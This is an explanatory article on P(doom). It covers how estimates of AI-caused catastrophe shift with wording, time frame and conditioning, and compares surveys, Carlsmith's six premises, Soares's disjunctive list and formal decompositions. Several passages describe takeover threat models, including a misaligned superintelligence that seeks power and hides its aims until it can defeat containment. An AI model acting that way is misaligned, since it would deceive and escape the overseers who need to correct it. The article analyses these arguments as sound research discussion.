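# P(doom): how people form and hold high estimates of AI catastrophe

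## What a P(doom) claims, and how the wording changes the number

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which AI systems run the world and people can never take back control. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of X. Researchers, executives, officials and journalists have given figures from near zero to above 99%.

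A P(doom) is a credence, or degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event finds it about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Insurers can work out the rate of house fires from past cases, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, so a P(doom) has to rest on judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hinton still put his own figure between 10% and 20%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these numbers.

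People who worry about AI catastrophe mainly fear that someone could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen, or that humans could lose control of the AI itself. Fear of losing control usually centres on superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best human minds, and on alignment, the unsolved problem of making such a system do what its builders intend.

The term seems to have started with a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. For more than a decade, the forum's readers and some AI researchers used it as shorthand. Newspapers took it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, began to warn publicly about the risks of AI.

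### The statements of September 2026

P(doom) returned to the news on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him on X. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger wrote that he personally thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

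The 10% estimate is Hubinger's. Coxon's posts, as the press quoted them, contain no percentage. He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Some outlets combined the two statements. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attaches Coxon's name and date to Hubinger's number, although the article's list of key points attributes the figure to Hubinger with the right time span. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* makes a similar mistake. It credits "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" with the estimate and changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", though the article itself has both right.

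If a 10% risk is spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, it comes to about 1% a year, and between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. A reporter who keeps the 10% but changes the date from 2036 to 2030 has therefore more than doubled the claimed risk.

### Four choices behind every figure

A listener can't tell what Hubinger or anyone else is claiming without knowing which event the speaker means, by what date, whether the figure assumes that someone builds a very advanced AI, and whether it assumes that society responds to the danger.

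Doom can mean that every human dies, or something looser. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in the same week of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Many people count a permanent loss of control, and forecasters sometimes use the death of 10% of people as the threshold. These events overlap, but none is just a milder version of another. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity need not be an existential catastrophe, because civilisation could recover, whereas a permanent takeover would be one even if it killed nobody. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer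 scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a range of 5% to 50% in October 2026, depending on the definition of doom.

A longer time window can only raise the probability of catastrophe or leave it unchanged, because every catastrophe before 2036 is also a catastrophe before 2100. Many published figures have no date, so readers have to guess whether the estimate covers a decade, a lifetime or all of the future.

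**Whether someone builds advanced AI.** If doom could come only from superintelligence, a person's overall credence would equal the probability that someone builds it multiplied by the probability of doom if someone does. Hubinger added in a follow-up post that current models pose a "low" risk and that he is worried about superintelligence. His 10% must then already include his doubt about whether superintelligence will arrive within ten years. If he put the probability of its arrival at one half (he has not given a figure), his credence in extinction given its arrival would be above 20%. Christiano's statement of September 2026 is entirely conditional. He expects that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and most people could die.

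**Whether society responds.** An estimate that assumes society won't respond can differ greatly from a forecast of what will happen. In a note to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a sceptic about superintelligence, lists Hubinger's figure with two others. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, gives about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years. Williams's figure assumes no regulation and no slowdown, so someone who expects governments to act can accept it and still be fairly hopeful.

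### One person, three truthful answers

Suppose that a forecaster, Ana, has settled beliefs and does not change them. For simplicity she thinks that only superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe. She believes the following:

- There is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100.
- If someone does, there is a 50% chance that governments and companies respond strongly, with enforced safety rules and delays where needed, and a 50% chance that they carry on much as now.
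- The chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 45% if they carry on as now and 5% if they respond strongly.
- Half of the possible catastrophes kill everyone. The other half leave people alive but permanently without control.
- Half of the risk of each kind falls before 2050.

A journalist asks Ana for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. If someone builds superintelligence, she puts the probability at 25%, the average of 45% and 5%. She multiplies this by the 80% chance that someone builds it and answers 20%.

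Another journalist asks for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2050. Ana halves the 20% because she thinks only half of the catastrophes would cause extinction, halves it again because she thinks only half of the risk comes that early, and answers **5%**.

A campaigner asks how likely catastrophe is if someone builds superintelligence and society does nothing new about it. Ana answers **45%**.

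All three answers are honest and consistent, but one would make Ana seem relatively calm and another would make her seem alarmed. People with different beliefs can also give the same number. Ben shares all of Ana's beliefs except that he puts the risk without a response at 20%. If Ben gives that number and Ana gives her 20% for the whole century, they appear to agree, but Ben would answer Ana's question with 10%.

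Real forecasters show the same effect. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all of them specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), put it at 0.12%. FRI also asked about a wider group of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included extinction and cases where AI cuts the human population by half or more and greatly lowers wellbeing. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, gives the answers as 40% from the concerned group and 30% from the sceptics.

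The concerned group's figure doubled, and the sceptics' rose 250-fold. FRI changed the event and the date together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The sceptics' estimate of about a tenth of a percent therefore applies to only one of the questions. Karger says FRI spent about six months on definitions for its earlier forecasting tournament, because estimates in the literature referred to anything from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone. The definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe alone ran to three pages.

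### Named estimates

The table gives the most recent statement found for each of nine people, with whatever conditions the speaker attached.

| Person | Figure | Date | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | Reported September 2026 | Doom, within the next 100 years | Scribner |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reportedly) | 2026 | Within three years, with no regulation or slowdown | Klainerman |
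| Geoffrey Irving, computer scientist | About 50% | October 2026 | If someone creates superintelligence; no date | Klainerman |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly"; no date | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | About 20% | Undated | Doom, not defined further | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10–20% | August 2026 | AI causes human extinction; no date | Scribner |
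| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | CBS News |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | No figure | September 2026 | Expects permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without better alignment | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No figure; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Reported September 2026 | Doom, not defined further | Scribner |

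Hubinger's is the only numerical entry that specifies both the event and the date, so the figures don't form a reliable ranking. Irving's 50% is five times Hubinger's 10%, but if Irving thought superintelligence had a one in five chance of arriving within ten years, he would put the chance of a catastrophe in that period at 10% at most. No choice of definition is likely to reconcile Yampolskiy and LeCun, who are at the extremes. The table also leaves out thousands of researchers who have never published a number and are usually reached through surveys.

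### What researchers answer when the question changes

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. It carried out rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but in October 2025 the *FAQ* on its methods still described the 2024 results as forthcoming. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted.

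Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the extinction question and randomly assigned each respondent to one. All three concern human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
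| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Any extinction through loss of control is also an extinction through AI advances, so the loss-of-control wording describes a narrower event that cannot be more probable. Yet respondents who saw that wording gave higher answers. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. But random assignment should make the groups alike, and the 3.2-point difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error. The 2022 survey also showed a gap in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps mentioning a cause brings a concrete story to mind. The doubling of the median probably overstates the effect, since people like to answer in round numbers and a small shift in a group can move its median from 5 to 10.

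The 100-year limit hardly changed the estimates. Respondents may believe that nearly all of the risk falls within a century, or they may pay little attention to dates. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Grace and colleagues also asked people to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The extremely bad category, with human extinction as its example, received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean is below the 14% to 19% means of the extinction questions, even though respondents no longer had to allow for the chance that such machines never arrive, which should raise the estimate. The lower figure could make sense if much of the danger comes from weaker AI, but the format seems a more likely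 explanation, because people who must divide 100 points among several outcomes tend to leave fewer for the worst one.

In the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, "depending on how we asked", gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Either figure supports the claim that at least a large minority of these researchers take the risk seriously.

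The same respondents' forecasts of timing varied even more with wording, and a P(doom) with a date depends on timing. Respondents asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by given years put an even chance 34 years away, while those asked for the year at which it would reach given probabilities put it 17 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. The survey is also three years old. Its respondents thought AI would need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

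Later researchers have reused the general wording with other groups. At a public event at Harvard University, an audience answered a version that added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, which invites people to ignore society's response. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 50% before the event and 70% after it. The gap between 50% and the researchers' 5% doesn't show the effect of the added word, because the audience also chose to attend, came from a different population, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, after large advances in AI. Measuring the word's effect would require an experiment that changed only that word.

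*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers gave a typical answer of about 10% to the AI Impacts question. These models learn from human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself and may mostly reflect which figures people repeat.

### Percentages and long odds

FRI found the largest known effect of format. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity from June to October 2022. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

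FRI then asked the same public sample again, this time showing them ten reference odds, among them 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for death by lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. People filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction by AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

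It is hard to say which answer, if either, the respondents believed. Asking for percentages may push estimates up, because people who think an event absurdly unlikely will often write 1% or 2% as the smallest figure that comes naturally. The reference odds may push estimates down. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when FRI later removed the lowest of the reference odds, several people chose the lowest number left, so they may have meant only "very unlikely". Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, did something similar in the other direction when she told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist and put the probability at about 15%.

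FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than a "5% chance", though the two are equal. A person who wants to convey the same mild concern might therefore choose a lower probability when answering in odds. That could explain part of the 600,000-fold fall, but the examples probably explain most of it.

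Reference odds do not necessarily make answers worse. During the interview, Karger asked the presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she moved to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true value, which Karger gave as roughly 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer, and Karger said that FRI did not yet know whether such prompts help on average. Extinction by AI also has no known rate to check the new answer against.

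At the time of the interview FRI had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or AI specialists, which limits what it implies about the better-known estimates. Specialists usually have a view already, and superforecasters are practised with small probabilities, so both groups' estimates would probably move less. Grace and colleagues add that the researchers in their own survey who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, which makes a drop to one in millions seem unlikely for them. But even a shift far smaller than the public's would matter. If specialists' estimates fell by a factor of 100, 5% would become 1 in 2,000.

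### A forecast of other people's answers

Wording can also mislead the people who write up the results. In the first report from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The question was about the speed of progress, not extinction, but speed is one of the main inputs to a P(doom) with a date. Readers objected to FRI's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

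FRI asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the preceding years, not how likely rapid progress was. To show why the difference matters, titotal imagines an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened, and thinks the panel would report it 20% of the time if it hadn't. This expert's credence that the panel will choose "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. The share of panellists who will choose it is a different quantity, and the best guess at it depends on how FRI scores the forecast. For an expert with similar beliefs, titotal calculates a best guess of about 35% under the squared-error rule that FRI uses, and about 20% under a rule based on absolute error.

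FRI corrected the report to state that the average expert predicts 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the design, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", whereas FRI can count the panel's votes in 2030. He also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned one question out of 18. But the correction does not show how respondents understood the question, which ran to three and a half pages with its scenarios. One superforecaster who answered it, David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. Some of the answers behind the 23% are probably forecasts of the vote, and others are probably the respondents' own probabilities for the scenario itself.

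## How a chain of arguments becomes a number

Ana reached her 20% by multiplying the chance that someone builds superintelligence by the chance of catastrophe if they do. Most estimates that include a calculation are longer versions of this one. The forecaster breaks the prediction into claims, gives each a credence, and combines the credences. The result depends on both the credences and how the claims relate to each other.

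In a conjunctive argument, catastrophe happens only if several things all go wrong. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several failures is enough, so survival requires avoiding all of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a conjunctive catastrophe can't be more probable than its least probable condition, and a disjunctive one can't be less probable than its most probable cause.

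### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated how likely humanity is to permanently lose power to AI by 2070. He was concerned with systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people.

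| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product | Carlsmith's main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems, at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% | Progress may take longer |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Narrower tools may do the same work |
| 3. Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove or expose most power-seeking |
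| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures would come first and serve as warnings |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | Society may act after damage on that scale |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A future in the hands of AI might still be good |

Each credence is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 applies to a world where companies have released dangerous systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Dividing his total by the 65% for premise 1 gives a risk of about 8% if people become able to build such systems by 2070.

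Carlsmith called the figures unstable. When he put low-end and high-end credences into the same six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He later discussed the change in an essay on whether people should be able to predict their own updates. The note gives only the new total. Someone could double their P(doom) without noticing much change in their view of any single step, because six premises at 61% each multiply to about 5%, and six at 69% each multiply to about 11%.

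The 5% is also a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought such cases would add a percentage point or two.

### A list of things that must go right

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In 2022 he noticed that people took him to be predicting a long series of unlucky events. He answered that survival is the narrow target. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, counting only misaligned AI and leaving out deliberate misuse. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

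His list has about fifteen conditions in three groups. The first group concerns the state of the world. There must be some way to use early AGI that prevents disaster, a leading developer must know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. In the second, technical group, researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, largely without an AGI to study. In the last group, the developer's staff must tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, act on warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking or leaving with a breakaway team.

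If fifteen independent conditions each had an 80% chance of holding, all of them would hold only about 3.5% of the time. Soares doesn't do this multiplication, and he points out that the conditions are correlated, because a society that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. He accepts that adding more items to the list can't push the odds of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

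After this concession, most of Soares's 90% depends on one judgement, that people will handle AGI about as badly as he thinks the United States handled COVID-19. The fifteen items mainly illustrate that judgement. In an exchange with Soares, Carlsmith pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. A reader who thinks governments would respond to AI as they did to those accidents can accept every item on the list and still reject the 90%.

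Soares also admits that the conditions can substitute for one another. For instance, very good technical solutions might make up for a badly run team. A commenter on the essay objected that it leaves out warning shots, meaning early AI disasters that are bad enough to force a response but leave people able to make one.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the case for a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the central claim is that whoever builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to write the book's reasoning as a safety case, the kind of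 structured argument engineers use to show that a system is safe enough to run. On their reading, the conclusion requires four claims to all be true, so the argument is conjunctive even though Soares and Yudkowsky think doom is the default.

The book starts from the claim that current techniques can reach superintelligence, since capability has grown with computing power and data and no barrier is in sight. Barrett and colleagues accept that this trend describes the past well, but question whether it will hold all the way to superintelligence. Their doubt is weaker than it was when the book came out, now that AI systems solve problems that defeated mathematicians for generations. It also matters less to the claim in the book's title than to an overall P(doom), because the title already assumes that somebody builds superintelligence.

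The next claim is that such a system would not share human aims. Engineers train modern AI with gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. They don't write the system's goals into it, and nobody can tell what goals it has by looking at the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted, and they conclude that a superintelligence's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Even a system indifferent to people would threaten them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

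In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls objecting in early 2025 that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts that among the first-layer arguments, which come to mind at once and already have standard replies. Soares replies that a system able to design something that works in the real world must already be steering towards an outcome, whether or not we call that wanting. Carlsmith's objection is harder to answer. He grants that goals are hard to control, but he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might remove much of it. Humans also choose how they train an AI, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. On this view an AI's goals could be somewhat strange without being lethal, which is why he gave his third premise only 40%.

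The next claim is that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat any attempt to contain it. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues for a related claim, that AGI could quickly outperform humans, by listing many advantages AI would have over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, each of which would be enough alone. A list like this gives real support only if its items don't share a weakness, and these may share one, because they all depend on better thinking turning quickly into physical power. Carlsmith told Soares that takeover stories get harder to tell without advanced nanotechnology, engineered pathogens or unlimited hacking. They also get harder to tell if other people have powerful AI to defend themselves with.

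In a comment on Soares's 2022 essay, titotal objected that it put the chance of an early rogue AI winning near 100% without listing this as a premise. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with an analogy to Go. About a year passed between the first AI victory over a professional and the last human victory over a leading system, and one program surpassed 2,500 years of human play after roughly 72 hours of playing against itself. He called this a strong hint, but not proof, that science would go the same way. Unlike laboratory research or war, Go has fixed rules and instant results.

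Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity would get no second try, because a misaligned system would hide its aims until it could win, and no one would survive to learn from the mistake. Carlsmith answers that developers release systems in limited settings, watch what goes wrong and withdraw them. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares thinks this case will hardly ever arise, because few systems would be strong enough to do enormous damage but too weak to defeat humanity. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and said he was thinking of revising his fifth premise to reflect it.

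When a conclusion depends on four claims all being true, a high estimate requires near certainty about each. If each claim has a credence of 80%, conditional on the earlier ones, the total is 41%. At 95% each the total is 81%, and a total of 95% requires almost 99% for each. Barrett and colleagues suspected that nobody could fully answer all the significant objections to the case. They also noted that the argument for the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose, a ban on developing superintelligence, depends on two further claims that their book argues for much less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe, and that governments must act now. In her critical review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier similarly complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

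### One set of beliefs in both shapes

Suppose Dana assumes that someone will build superintelligence and thinks three safeguards matter. Developers' alignment methods might work, monitoring might catch a dangerous system in time, and governments might halt reckless projects. She gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working.

If one working safeguard is enough to prevent catastrophe, all three must fail for it to happen. Dana multiplies the three 50% chances of failure and gets a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. If all three must work for us to survive, the same multiplication gives a 12.5% chance of survival and an 87.5% chance of catastrophe.

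Both calculations treat the safeguards as unconnected, but Dana thinks the same haste and carelessness would undermine all three. She gives a 50% chance to a competent world, where each safeguard works 90% of the time, and a 50% chance to a careless one, where each works 10% of the time. Each safeguard still has a 50% chance of working overall. But if the first fails, the careless world becomes more likely, and the chance that the second fails rises to 82%. If both fail, the chance that the third does too is 89%. The chance that all three fail is then 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%.

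| | Any one safeguard is enough | Survival needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards unconnected | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Safeguards tend to fail together | 36.5% | 63.5% |

Allowing for the connection narrows the gap between the two totals from 75 points to 27. Arithmetic can't close the rest, because it depends on whether one safeguard can in fact substitute for another. If any two of the three safeguards would be enough, Dana's answer is exactly 50%.

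In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares objects to how Carlsmith checked his 5% estimate of catastrophe. Carlsmith had reworded every premise positively and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this was the same argument, since survival still needed only one premise to fail. He wrote that a real check requires also building an argument in which survival depends on several conditions all holding, then reconciling the two. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% respectively, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

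Carlsmith found the exercise useful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. If humanity would survive in 30% of the cases where at least one condition fails, its chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

### A formula with four factors

Some decompositions mix the two shapes. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use four probabilities in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which first appeared in 2025 and which they revised in April 2026. In the paper, Growiec and Prettner (2026) write p₁ for the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If it arrives, p₂ is the chance that it takes over the main decisions. If it takes over, p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that the goals turn out to be wrong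 later and the AI won't correct them. The formula is:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Arrival and takeover both have to happen, so their probabilities multiply. Disaster can then come by an immediate or a delayed route, and the probabilities of the two routes add. With every factor at 50%, the immediate route contributes 12.5% and the delayed one 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner call this scenario "Radically Agnostic".

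Answering 50% to every question isn't a neutral or agnostic position, because the resulting estimate depends mostly on how the questions are structured. Someone who gave 50% to each of Carlsmith's six premises would get a P(doom) of 1.6%. The same person would get 98.4% if she gave 50% to each of six independent conditions that must all hold for humanity to survive.

Growiec and Prettner also choose values for the factors that match well-known people's published estimates, and warn readers not to attribute these inputs to those people. For Yudkowsky's figure of above 95%, they use a 95% chance of arrival followed by certain takeover and certain misalignment. For the superforecasters' 0.38%, they use 20% for arrival and 10% for each of the other factors. Complete agnosticism gives a total near 20%, but so does certain arrival with a 30% chance of takeover, so people with the same total can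 hold different beliefs. The exercise is not evidence for any of the totals, because Growiec and Prettner chose the inputs to reproduce them. The formula also leaves out catastrophes without an AI takeover, such as misuse by people, so they regard the full risk as higher.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks arguments like Carlsmith's tend to produce estimates that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25% chance of nomination, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

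*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online explanation of the idea, describes several errors. Forecasters may estimate the probability of each stage without assuming that the earlier stages have happened. Even those who know to do this find it hard to imagine how much the earlier stages would have changed their minds. They may also treat a stage as necessary when events could skip it. Trump, for example, skipped the contested convention that Silver had listed last. And because people prefer middling probabilities, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way.

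Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith. He argued that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so the total for an argument with n steps drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that the method had produced it. Soares's own quick figures for a three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he filled in the six-premise version he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he too had not conditioned each premise enough on the earlier ones.

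Carlsmith had tried the same comparison. His three-premise version gave 4.6%, slightly below the 5.1% from six premises, so lengthening the argument didn't lower his answer. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith already knew the six-premise result when he wrote the shorter version.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method. Yudkowsky had held up Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, as a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. He argued that splitting a question makes people think about each step, and that businesses routinely do it to estimate how many website visitors will buy something. He added that Yudkowsky had given only two examples. Trump's nomination is weak evidence on its own, because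 events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and even *Multiple Stage Fallacy* allows that a low estimate in 2015 might have been reasonable.

The opposite mistake is to not split a claim at all. Someone who gives 60% to "AI takes over" may never notice that the phrase covers several separate events, one of them quite doubtful. Carlsmith makes this point in his report, and in his exchange with Soares he gave the extreme example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone who refuses to split that prediction will overrate it. Carlsmith wants to split an argument where its uncertainties are separate, and to make any common cause that links the steps a premise of its own, as Dana did when she asked how competent her world was. A good split also lets a forecaster change one figure when new evidence arrives without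 changing the others, as one forum author later did.

### What experiments show about chains and lists

People misjudge combined events even in simple games of chance. In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. One bet, with a 50% chance of winning, was on drawing a red marble from a half-red bag. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, although this has a 48% chance. They also preferred the 50% bet to getting at least one red in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

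People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain happens and underestimate the chance that at least one of many things happens. For P(doom), these errors push in opposite directions. Someone who reads Carlsmith's six steps as a single story, without multiplying, will probably put catastrophe too high. Someone who reads Soares's list the same way will probably put survival too high, and so catastrophe too low. Bar-Hillel's result concerns people who judge a chain as a whole, so it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's complaint. Multiplying corrects the error she found but can introduce the one he describes.

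People can even judge a chain to be more likely than one of its own links. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the conjunction fallacy and reported their main experiments on it in 1983. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

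Professional forecasters also gave higher estimates for a more detailed scenario. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a 1982 forecasting conference about events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and a second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern among AI researchers, who gave higher answers when the extinction question mentioned loss of control.

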